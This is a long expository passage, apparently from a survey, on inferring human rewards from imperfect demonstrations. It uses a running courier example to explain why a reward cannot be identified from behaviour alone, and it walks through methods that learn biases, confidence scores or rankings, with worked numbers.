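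They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. The argument has two steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces π, so a program for any compatible pair is almost a program for π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. Given a program for π, each pair in the table takes only a few more lines of code. So all three are close to the minimum.

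Reversing a pair is just as easy. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. A courier who wants to save money and is good at it makes the same trips as one who wants to waste money and is equally good at doing the opposite of what she wants. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative.

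Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if long running times also count against a pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it could still allow an artificial pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

#### Where the argument is less than a proof

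Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the courier's true planner and reward have the code "0" and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or putting a minus sign in front of both, add at most a constant c to a program's length. They call a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

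The size of c matters more than this suggests. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits would favour one pair over another by about a million to one. The favoured pair would not necessarily be the true one, though.

The other informal step concerns the pair we would like to find, the one that matches people's judgements about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably more complex than the pairs in the table. They can't prove this, because a formal definition of a reasonable pair would already go most of the way to solving the problem. They offer three kinds of evidence:

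- A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The pair would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. The pair would therefore contain information about whoever is judging the courier, as well as about her.
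- Nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from errors, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the last point is weak evidence, but their conclusion doesn't depend much on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the others, a preference for simplicity would leave them nearly tied, and so wouldn't rule out the reversed pair.

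### Learning the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. Shah and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could find such biases without being given a list of them.

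The planner is a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculation that finds the value of each state. Training can make it imitate a biased version of that calculation. To infer a reward, the algorithm holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's output matches the demonstrator's policy.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption is hard to make precise. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah pointed out that a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the algorithm used one neural network for all the tasks, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Even so, the assumption doesn't rule out a demonstrator who pursues the opposite of her reward in every task, so they tried adding two further assumptions.

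One approach was to assume that the rewards in some tasks were known. The algorithm trained the network on 7,000 policies from those tasks, then froze it and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 other policies.

The other approach was to assume that the demonstrator is *near-optimal*. The algorithm first trained the planner, a neural network, to imitate simulated optimal agents. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the demonstrator, with no known rewards.

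The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. There were twelve simulated demonstrators. Six were noiseless: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and two that misjudged the chance of slipping. The other six added Boltzmann noise to the same behaviour. The scores give the true reward that a planner earned by optimising the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

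| Treatment of the demonstrator's planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume it is optimal | 67.0 |
| Assume it is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| Learn it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learn it together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4 |
| Learn it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6 |

The version in the bottom row illustrates the theorem. It predicted demonstrators' actions better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly in new grids with different walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal.

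The gains from learning the planner were modest because the network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score on the optimal demonstrator was 98.1, compared with about 87 for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from the network's poor planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this only for noiseless demonstrators. On the naïve discounter, the exact planner scored 96.1 without modelling the bias, while the planner learned from known rewards scored 91.1. But the exact planner scored under 9 on two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 71.9 over all twelve demonstrators, less than either learned planner.

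Assuming near-optimality means assuming that people mostly succeed at what they attempt. This rules out a courier who always does the opposite of what she wants, but it doesn't settle whether she took C because of the satnav or the view, since a good driver could take it for either reason.

Observing people whose rewards are known provides more evidence. If the courier still takes C on a day when her employer pays her only for speed, she is probably lost. This assumes that she cares only about the pay and plans the same way on ordinary days. Such rewards are hard to arrange with real people. Filan suggested paying them in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one. The reward is linear in the number of tickets only if people treat probabilities correctly, which is itself an assumption about the planner.

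### Learning the reward directly

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also start with behaviour whose reward they know, but they train a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour instead of learning a planner. Each training task comes with recorded trajectories and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One part of the network condenses the trajectories into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of those predictions.

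With enough data, the predicted reward provably approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. A planner that optimises this average achieves the highest expected reward possible with the same information. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, that training finds the best possible fit, and that people behave in the same way and have the same mix of rewards in training and in use.

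Under those conditions the behaviour can be as irrational as one likes. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, or pick up an object and place it somewhere. Their demonstrations included:

- noisy ones, in which the arm headed for the goal but often moved at random;
- misdirected ones, in which it reached for the wrong place, at the extreme the mirror image of the goal;
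- "hard" ones, in which it circled around the wrong place;
- gestures, in which it reached towards the goal without picking anything up.

The method inferred rewards from gestures alone, and a robot trained on them to pick up and place the object scored 0.822, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. Training on the true reward gave 0.903. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored zero or less, as expected, since they try to match a demonstrator who never lifts the object.

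Misdirected demonstrations caused fewer problems than very noisy ones. Once the network has learned that the demonstrator reaches towards the mirror image of the goal, it can work out the exact goal from the reach, whereas noise destroys information. So behaviour can be entirely wrong and still be informative, as Chan and colleagues also found when the observer had the right model of a bias.

The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. With "hard" demonstrations, 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task, it scored 0.50 at reaching and 0.02 at picking and placing. With 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.78. When the labelled states missed regions that the robot later explored, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot exploited them.

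Schwarzer and colleagues also adapted the method to Shah and colleagues' grids. It scored close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator and did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards in all twelve cases. This suggests that an inaccurate planner had limited the earlier results and that known rewards contain enough information to correct for these biases.

The rewards in these tests came from a simulator. With real people, someone has to find out what they wanted before the method can learn anything, and even correct labels may not be enough to tell what a particular person wants. Suppose a training set contains many money-savers who always take C, some because they are lost and the others because they get 3 units of reward from the river view. If their logs look the same, the network can learn only how common each type is. When 60 per cent like the view, C is worth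 −5.8 + 0.6 × 3 = −4.0 on average, slightly less than B at −3.8. The planner therefore sends all of them down B, although 60 per cent prefer C.

### Fixing part of the answer in advance

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models avoid most of the problem by assuming that their hidden-payoff model is the planner. The observer still needs to know the discount factor and the decision maker's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe how economists add assumptions until only one reward fits.

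*Rational expectations* is the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what actually happened. In the courier's case, this assumption rules out a mistake before anyone looks at her log. She must know that B is faster and has the same toll, so she must be choosing her route for the view or some other benefit. Economists can also fix the reward and infer beliefs, as in the study of tennis serves. In both cases, they need outside information about either beliefs or the reward to infer the other.

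An observer can also infer the discount factor by restricting the reward. An *exclusion restriction* assumes that something affects future rewards but not the current one. Suppose that on Fridays, but not on Thursdays, a trip on A earns a bonus worth 1 unit at the next step. If beta is 1 and the courier's log odds of choosing A over B are 0.9 higher on Fridays, her discount factor is 0.9. This works only if her preference between the routes is otherwise the same on both days. If she also favors A on Fridays because it gets her home sooner, the observer will overestimate how much she cares about the future.

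Even with beliefs and the discount factor fixed, one unknown number remains for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity left. Economists usually remove it with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they claim to know. Write a* for the anchor action in state s. Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward then gives

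v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a*) v(s′) = r(s,a*) − λ log π(a*|s).

Everything on the right is known, so each state contributes one linear equation and one unknown value, v(s). Solving these equations gives the values, and the same formula then gives all the other rewards. On the earlier map with 100 states, the anchor actions supply the 100 numbers that the policy leaves out.

The setting can provide a reference point for inferring rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments. The study assumed that a reader who quits gets a payoff of zero from then on, which was enough to separate enjoyment of the current instalment from anticipation of later ones.

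But a model with the wrong anchor can fit the data just as well as one with the right anchor. Recall the courier who stops at a bakery on 69 per cent of her trips. She slightly dislikes stopping (−0.1) but gains 1 unit once she is there. An observer who sets the reward at the bakery to zero will conclude that she enjoys the stop itself (0.8), and will still predict 69 per cent exactly. If the bakery then starts selling out on half her visits, and an empty shop is worth nothing to her, she will stop on 59 per cent of trips, but the observer will still predict 69 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the reward obtained by such a normalisation as one representative of a class of rewards that produce the same behaviour.

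Some predictions are the same for every reward in the class, and Rawat and Rust cite recent work on how to identify them. For example, if the toll on A goes up, the courier on C will stay there whether she is lost or likes the view, so an observer can predict this without knowing which is true. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems. It examines which actions a system might take in a changed environment, given the models of the world consistent with its past behaviour. Such predictions can be useful, but they don't show whether the courier is lost and would benefit from a new satnav.

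### What people assume about each other

People constantly judge that someone made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how others are likely to go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

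In the courier's case, most people would probably assume that a driver learns her own route within a few weeks. They would therefore think that a new courier who takes C is lost, but that one who has taken it for a year has a reason. Both judgements seem sensible, but they depend on that assumption and don't follow from the trips alone.

Such assumptions may come partly from experience. Each of us knows of many occasions when we wanted one thing and did another, so we each have a private set of behaviours with known rewards. We could generalise from these to other people, but we would still have to assume that they resemble us, and disagreements between cultures suggest that this works better with some people than with others. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, human judges split almost evenly on whether a diner preferred donuts or the vegetarian cafe.

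How a person reaches a decision is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and she calls his bet even though he is betting as if his hand is stronger. She may want to win money and think she will because her cards are good. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think she will lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

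If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is *below* a half. But the reader would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" stands for that. With a human Alice, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the chance of winning.

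## How can confidence scores for demonstrations be used?

A log of trips can't show whether the courier took route C by mistake, but her dispatcher may remember that she was ill that day, or she may say that she missed a turning. A *confidence score* expresses this kind of knowledge as a number, usually between 0 and 1, that an algorithm can use. It can apply to a whole demonstration or to a single action.

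### What a score measures

Wu and colleagues define the score as the probability that a state-action pair came from an optimal policy, so even the best action can score below 1. Suppose two drivers share the van and made the ten trips in the log between them. One always takes B, the best route for a driver who wants to save money, and made six of the trips. The other is careless and made one trip on B, two on A and one on C. The good driver made six of the seven trips on B, so a trip on B scores 6/7, or about 0.86. Trips on A and C score zero because only the careless driver took those routes.

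A score can instead measure how good a demonstration is. A money-saver loses 1.4 units by taking A and 2 by taking C, so A should score somewhat higher than C. Wu and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr in which people estimate the total reward of each trajectory. Wu and colleagues consider this harder than judging optimality, because many reward functions share the same optimal policy. For example, a dispatcher may be sure that B is the best route without knowing whether its total reward is −3.8 or −38.

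A score can also record how unsure the demonstrator was, which is different from how well they chose. The courier with false beliefs about the tolls was wrong every day without ever feeling unsure, while another driver may hesitate at every junction and still choose well.

### Who supplies the scores

Wu and colleagues envision annotators assigning the confidence scores. They point out that even professional basketball has about 14 turnovers a game, and that a spectator who could never play at that level can recognise many of the mistakes. Annotators need to know what good behaviour looks like but don't need the skill to produce it, so scoring demonstrations can be cheaper than collecting flawless ones.

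The learner can also estimate scores itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) infers the reward weights and the confidence score beta together from people's demonstrations on a robot arm. A low beta means no weighting of the robot's known features explains the movement well. The person may have been careless, or may have cared about something the features leave out. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) gives less weight to demonstrations that add more entropy to the fitted model, but someone has to decide in advance how many demonstrations the learner must trust.

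Very few studies, if any, use demonstrators' own reports or hesitation to infer a reward. Research on hesitation is mostly about robots that display it, as in *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), a dataset of hesitant movements taught by dancers. The closest evidence comes from people choosing between two options. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the time someone takes to choose is very easy to record, and that slower choices suggest weaker preferences. The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up to a threshold, and does so faster when the preference is strong.

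*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn how strong preferences are. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. This makes sense because someone with a strong preference makes the same choice nearly every time, so the choice alone doesn't show how strong it is.

It isn't obvious how to carry this over to demonstrations. If the courier pauses at the fork between A and B, the two routes may be about equally good for her, which would put w near 3/8. In that case, the pause is evidence about her reward, and an observer who gave the trip less weight because of it would lose that evidence. But she may also have paused because she was lost, or to let a cyclist pass.

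### Discounting one bad trip

With beta at 1, the courier's four trips on A favour the time-saver (w = 0.6) over the money-saver (w = 0.2) by 534 to 1. Her one trip on C lowers the odds to 1.9 to 1. We can now give the trip on C a confidence score of 0.1 and the other trips a score of 1.

The simplest response is to drop the trip, which restores the odds to 534 to 1. This requires a cut-off for confidence scores, and it discards any information the trip could have provided.

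The observer can also use the score as beta for that trip. With beta = 0.1, a time-saver takes C on 20 per cent of trips and a money-saver on 30 per cent, so the trip favours the money-saver by only 1.52 to 1. The overall odds are then about 350 to 1.

Another way is to raise the trip's likelihood to the power 0.1, which counts it as a tenth of a trip. The trip's likelihood ratio was originally 279 to 1 in favour of the money-saver. Raising 279 to the power 0.1 reduces that to 1.76 to 1, so the overall odds are about 304 to 1.

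These two answers differ because of the denominator in the Boltzmann formula. When each route's reward is measured relative to the driver's best route, C is 7.8 units worse for the time-saver and 2 units worse for the money-saver. Both methods reduce the difference of 5.8 to 0.58. The denominator favours the time-saver by 0.17 on the same logarithmic scale, and the power shrinks this tenfold too, to 0.02. A beta of 0.1 instead describes a driver who chooses almost at random, so the observer recalculates the probabilities of all three routes, and the denominator still contributes 0.16. Subtracting the denominator's contribution leaves 0.56 for the power and 0.42 for the lower beta, and the exponentials of these are 1.76 and 1.52.

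Lowering beta doesn't always weaken the evidence more than using the score as a power does. If one of the trips on A had a score of 0.1, it would favour the time-saver by 1.35 to 1 with the score as beta, but by only 1.17 to 1 with it as a power.

If the score is a probability, there is a more direct way to use it. Suppose the dispatcher thinks there was a 10 per cent chance that the courier was paying attention that day, and that otherwise she picked a route at random. The probability of the trip is then

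0.1 × P(C|w) + 0.9 × 1/3,

which is 0.300 for the time-saver and 0.310 for the money-saver. The overall odds are about 517 to 1. The dispatcher has to judge her attention without knowing which route she took, because the formula already counts the route as evidence.

### Turning scores into weights

Wu and colleagues assume that the recorded pairs are a mixture. Write x for a state-action pair. A share α of the data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from one or more worse ones:

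p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x).

If r(x) is the score, Bayes' rule gives

p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α.

So the learner can weight each recorded pair by r/α, which turns an average over the mixed data into an average over the optimal policy's data. The mean score is an estimate of α. For the two drivers who share the van, α is 0.6. Each trip on B gets a weight of 0.86/0.6 = 1.43 and the other trips get zero, so B's weighted share is 0.7 × 1.43 = 1, its share under the optimal policy. Wu and colleagues multiply the demonstrator's term in GAIL's objective by this weight.

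#### Scoring the rest of the data

Scoring every pair would be expensive. Wu and colleagues' first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), trains a classifier on a few scored pairs and many unscored ones, then uses it to score the rest. An ordinary classifier needs examples labelled as optimal or not, and nobody has these here. But Bayes' rule lets each scored pair count partly as one and partly as the other. If the classifier outputs g(x) and ℓ is its loss, the expected loss is

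R(g) = E[ r ℓ(g(x)) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g(x)) ].

To make use of the unscored pairs, the method takes a share b of the ℓ(−g) term away from the scored pairs and adds it back as an average over the unscored ones:

R(g) = E_scored[ r(ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + (1 − b) ℓ(−g) ] + E_unscored[ b ℓ(−g) ].

The expected value stays the same because both sets come from the same mixture, but the larger unscored set usually gives a more precise estimate. Wu and colleagues set b to the unscored share of the data. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−z), the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^−g). The hinge loss of a support vector machine won't work because the machine's output doesn't convert reliably into a probability.

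#### Matching the whole mixture

Any error in the predicted scores carries over into the second step. Wu and colleagues' other method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting scores. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds bad behaviour to the learner's own, so that it compares p with

p′ = α p_π + (1 − α) p_non,

where p_π is the learner's distribution of state-action pairs. The two are equal only if p_π equals p_opt. For the shared van, this means adding the careless driver's four trips to six by the learner. The total matches the log only if the learner always takes B. No separate sample of bad behaviour exists, so the method approximates one by giving each scored pair a weight of (1 − r)/(1 − α).

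When α is small, the learner makes up little of the mixture and its behaviour hardly affects the reward it receives, so it learns slowly. In practice Wu and colleagues replace α with a number that is never below 0.7, although α was about one third in their experiments. With those figures, an exact match would be

p_π = 0.48 p_opt + 0.52 p_non,

which is a learner that behaves badly slightly more than half the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a bias but report near-optimal policies in four of their five tasks. Either training never reached the exact match, or much of the "non-optimal" behaviour earned nearly as much as the optimal policy.

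#### Results with simulated annotators

In each of the five tasks, a simulated robot had to run, hop or swim. A fully trained policy and two earlier versions of it each supplied a third of the state-action pairs. A classifier trained on the demonstration data, rather than human annotators, gave confidence scores to a random fifth of the pairs. The datasets ranged from 20 pairs for the hopper, four of them scored, to 2,500 for the half-cheetah.

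On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal, GAIL trained on only the scored pairs, with weights, reached at least 0.4 in four tasks and about 0.2 on the walker. GAIL on the same pairs without weights did worse in every task. The two new methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, did much better than both, and also did better than GAIL trained on all the data without scores. 2IWIL learned faster than IC-GAIL, which can help when practice in the environment is limited. The gains were smaller on the walker, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the scores containing too little information. Both new methods improved with more unscored data.

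Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores on one task, a four-legged "ant". They found both methods quite robust to the noise and concluded that the methods would also work with scores from human annotators, who make mistakes. I don't think this follows, because the scores enter both objectives linearly, so random errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but an annotator's consistent errors don't.

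### What it takes to get a reward

2IWIL and IC-GAIL produce policies, so an observer who wants a reward has to put the weights into an IRL method. In maximum entropy IRL, for example, the observer can multiply each trip's log-likelihood by its weight, which is equivalent to raising the likelihood to that power. The learner then matches the weighted feature averages. *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (2023) uses the same Bayes step within an IRL method.

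Removing mistakes also removes information about the reward. Trips in the shared van's log average 15 minutes and 1.60 euros, which maximum entropy IRL can fit with moderate reward weights. After confidence weighting, every trip is on B, and the averages are 15 minutes and 1 euro. No finite reward makes a Boltzmann-rational driver take B every time, so the fitted reward weights grow without limit. The observer learns only that w is at most 3/8, as with an optimal courier who always takes B. The discarded trips could have narrowed this range if the same driver had made them and followed the Boltzmann formula.

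AIRL, whose reward remains usable after training, can also learn from weighted data. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares its own method with a version of 2IWIL rebuilt on AIRL.

### Learning the scores from a few rankings

Their method, CAIL, treats every pair's score as an unknown. It needs no scores from people, only a ranking of a few trajectories from best to worst. It has two loops:

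- The inner loop runs AIRL on the demonstrations, weighted by the current scores, and trains a policy and a reward.
- The outer loop calculates the returns of the ranked trajectories under the learned reward. It then changes the scores to reduce a penalty, which grows when the reward puts two trajectories in the wrong order.

The penalty depends on the scores only through their effect on training. To work out this effect, CAIL takes a trial step. Write θ for the learner's parameters, cᵢ for the score of pair i, Lᵢ for the loss from imitating that pair and μ for the step size. The trial step is

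θ′ = θ − μ Σ cᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ).

By the chain rule, the penalty L_out changes with the score at the rate

∂L_out(θ′)/∂cᵢ = −μ ∇L_out(θ′) · ∇Lᵢ(θ).

If imitating pair i would improve the ranking, the two gradients point in similar directions and this rate is negative, so CAIL raises the pair's score. If imitating the pair would make the ranking worse, CAIL lowers its score. CAIL then discards the trial step and takes a real one with the new scores.

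Rankings may not be enough to expose a bad trip, though. Suppose a simplified CAIL fits only w to the courier's four trips on A and one on C, with beta at 1. A dispatcher who knows the courier is in a hurry ranks A above B and B above C. With all five trips at full weight, the best fit is w = 0.41, which already gives the right order because A ranks above B whenever w is above 3/8. The penalty is therefore zero, and lowering the score of the trip on C can't reduce it further, even though the estimate would rise to 1 without that trip.

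#### How well CAIL worked

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on a simulated reaching task, the simulated ant, and simulated and real robot arms that had to move a bottle past an obstacle. The demonstrations ranged from near-optimal to complete failures, and the learner received rankings for 5 per cent of them.

| Task | Closest rival | p-value of CAIL's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | a ranking method | 0.000005 |
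| Ant | 2IWIL | 0.14 |
| Simulated arm | 2IWIL | 0.10 |
| Real arm | AIRL | 0.02 |

CAIL had the highest average return in all four comparisons, but only two of its advantages were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It also beat 2IWIL on the ant task when Zhang and colleagues removed all the optimal demonstrations (p = 0.007).

The comparison with 2IWIL was not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues had no real scores to give it. They instead converted the rankings into evenly spaced scores, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst. A time-saver's trip on B would get 0.5, although its reward is 77 per cent of the way from C's to A's. Zhang and colleagues attribute 2IWIL's weaker results to this even spacing. The comparison therefore shows that learned scores can beat crude ones, but it does not show that they would beat careful human scores.

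CAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, as *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out.

### When common mistakes earn high scores

Some methods estimate scores from the unlabelled demonstrations alone. BCND, a 2021 method by Sasaki and Yamashina, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, weights each recorded action by the probability that the cloned policy gives it, and clones again using those weights. Rare actions lose weight with each round. In a simplified version, each round multiplies a route's share of the log by its share in the current policy, then rescales. The courier's shares of 20 per cent for A, 70 for B and 10 for C become 7, 91 and 2 after one round. This is a clear improvement if the courier wants to save money.

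But the method favours common actions, even when they are mistakes. If an outdated satnav sends the courier down C on nine trips out of ten, one round raises C's share from 90 per cent to 99, and a second raises it to 99.9. Each round gives the mistake more weight because the algorithm's only evidence that an action is good is how often the demonstrator takes it. Mistakes do less harm when they differ. If B had 40 per cent of the trips and A and C had 30 per cent each, repeated rounds would still settle on B.

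WGAIL, also from 2021, calculates its weights from GAIL's discriminator and the learner's policy. The WGAIL paper shows that the best weight for an action is proportional to the exponential of its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The discriminator helps to estimate the advantage. But GAIL trains the discriminator to treat every demonstration as a good example, so when most of them are bad, the discriminator can favour learners that behave badly.

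Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested BCND and WGAIL on the simulated ant while reducing the share of optimal data from one half to one sixth. With half the data optimal, BCND clearly beat plain cloning and WGAIL did best. With less than a quarter optimal, BCND did worse than plain cloning, and WGAIL fell to about GAIL's level.

Wang and colleagues' own method, UID, does not use precise scores. When it trains the discriminator, it discounts the part of the demonstrations that resembles the learner's current behaviour. An untrained learner behaves badly, so this part is mostly the bad demonstrations, and the reward is initially higher for the good ones. The discounted part changes as the learner improves. Wang and colleagues prove that at the optimum the learner matches the whole mixture, including the bad demonstrations,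 so the benefit has to come from the order in which it learns. UID still beat GAIL in four of six tests, with differences significant at the 5 per cent level. It also did best of five methods on a nut-fitting task with ten human demonstrations, only three of which Wang and colleagues counted as optimal.

A small set of demonstrations known to be good lets the learner rely on something other than frequency. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, use such a set to repair bad demonstrations instead of weighting them. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the good set. They then add noise to the bad demonstrations and use the network to clean up the result. They make these repairs before imitation starts because methods that learn scores and a policy together can be unstable. For IRL, though, a repaired trip can't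 be evidence about the courier's reward in the way a real trip is, because she never took it.

### Weights from estimated value

Several newer methods ask how much an action achieves instead of how common it is. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, train an ensemble of networks to estimate Q. One version of their method weights each demonstrated action by the probability that it is better than the learner's own action:

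weight = Φ( (Q_demo − Q_own) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_own) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, each Q is an average over the ensemble, and each σ measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose the learner thinks B saves time and sees demonstrations of A and C. If the average estimates are right and each σ is 1, the trip on A gets a weight of 0.90 and the trip on C almost zero. Early in training, with each σ at 10, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.34. So the learner partly copies both until it has enough evidence to tell them apart.

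In a block-stacking task, this approach succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for an existing method. But the learner received a reward from the environment, which an IRL observer does not have.

*SARM* (2025) uses a reward model, trained beforehand on video, that estimates how much progress each stretch of a robot demonstration makes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains its value model with information about retries, so that it can give a lower score to the short stretch where something went wrong. If a driver makes one wrong turn, for example, a single score for the whole trajectory would also penalise the good driving before and after it. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026), which learns from ordinary users' demonstrations, describes weights for single actions, segments or whole trajectories. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tries to extrapolate from noisy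 demonstrations to what the person meant to do.

Which of these methods is best is hard to say because they start from different information. 2IWIL needs confidence scores, CAIL needs rankings, SARM needs a trained reward model, and Zhu and colleagues' method needs the reward itself. Most of these methods are also designed to learn a better policy, so getting a robot to stack blocks more reliably does not prove that a method would recover a person's reward more accurately.

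### When the scores are wrong

Suppose the trip on C should get a score of 0.1, but the annotator scores it too high. The table gives the odds in favour of the time-saver after all five trips.

| Score for the trip on C | Used as beta | Used as a power | Used as the chance she was paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 350 to 1 | 304 to 1 | 517 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 38 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 413 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
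| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

An overconfident score does much less damage in the last column. A time-saver who was paying attention would take C so rarely that even a 10 per cent chance that she chose at random is a far better explanation for the trip. The trip can then favour the money-saver by at most 3.6 to 1. This protection disappears only if the annotator is completely certain that she was paying attention.

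If an annotator halves every confidence score r, the average score α halves too, so 2IWIL's weights r/α stay the same. IC-GAIL also uses 1 − r, so halving the scores can affect it.

Pooling scores from several people is riskier because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a cautious person may score a demonstration lower than an optimistic person would. Suppose a strict annotator gives each trip on A 0.4 and a generous one gives the trip on C 0.8. Even if each annotator ranks trips correctly by their own standards, the five trips now favour the money-saver by 7 to 1 when the scores are used as powers. If both annotators score some of the same trips, the observer can estimate how their standards differ and correct for it.

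The most serious bias is a wrong idea of what the demonstrator wants. The courier's full log of seven trips on B, two on A and one on C favours the money-saver by about a million to one. An annotator who assumes that every courier is in a hurry would give the trips on A a score of 1 and the others 0. The two remaining trips favour the time-saver by 23 to 1. More trips scored this way would only make the observer more confident in the annotator's assumption.

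Annotators therefore need to know what the courier wants. People can often recognise a bad route without being able to say how much a minute is worth, so asking them for w directly may not work. Scores are most useful in that situation, provided they reflect the courier's aims and not the annotator's own.

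## Can a learner do better than the demonstrators it learns from?

Suppose a trainee courier wants to save money (w = 0.2) but has never heard of route B. He has made three trips, one on route A, one on C, and one on a motorway link, D, which takes 12 minutes and costs 5 euros. These trips are worth −5.2, −5.8 and −6.4 respectively, while B would be worth −3.8. To do better than his best trip, a learner has to find a route he never took.

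Maximum entropy IRL, by contrast, fits weights that reproduce his average trip, which took 15.7 minutes and cost 3.33 euros. The fitted weights are +0.14 per minute and +0.55 per euro, which would mean he likes long drives and paying tolls. A planner with these weights takes D, the worst of the four routes. The model assumes he could have taken B and chose not to, so the fitted reward has to make a short, cheap trip unattractive.

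Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove a general version of this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. If an observer pools the same number of trajectories from each of several demonstrators and treats them all as one expert's, the policy fitted by maximum entropy IRL earns exactly the demonstrators' average return, because it matches their average features. Optimising the fitted reward further can bring the return above that average, as it did for the courier with ten logged trips, or below it, as it does for the trainee.

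A little extra information can prevent this. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if it knows which features are good and which are bad. In the trainee's case, minutes and tolls are both bad. Route B has fewer of each than his average trip, so it is better than his average for every w. But someone has to supply the features and specify whether each is good or bad, which is difficult when the input is, say, the pixels of a video game.

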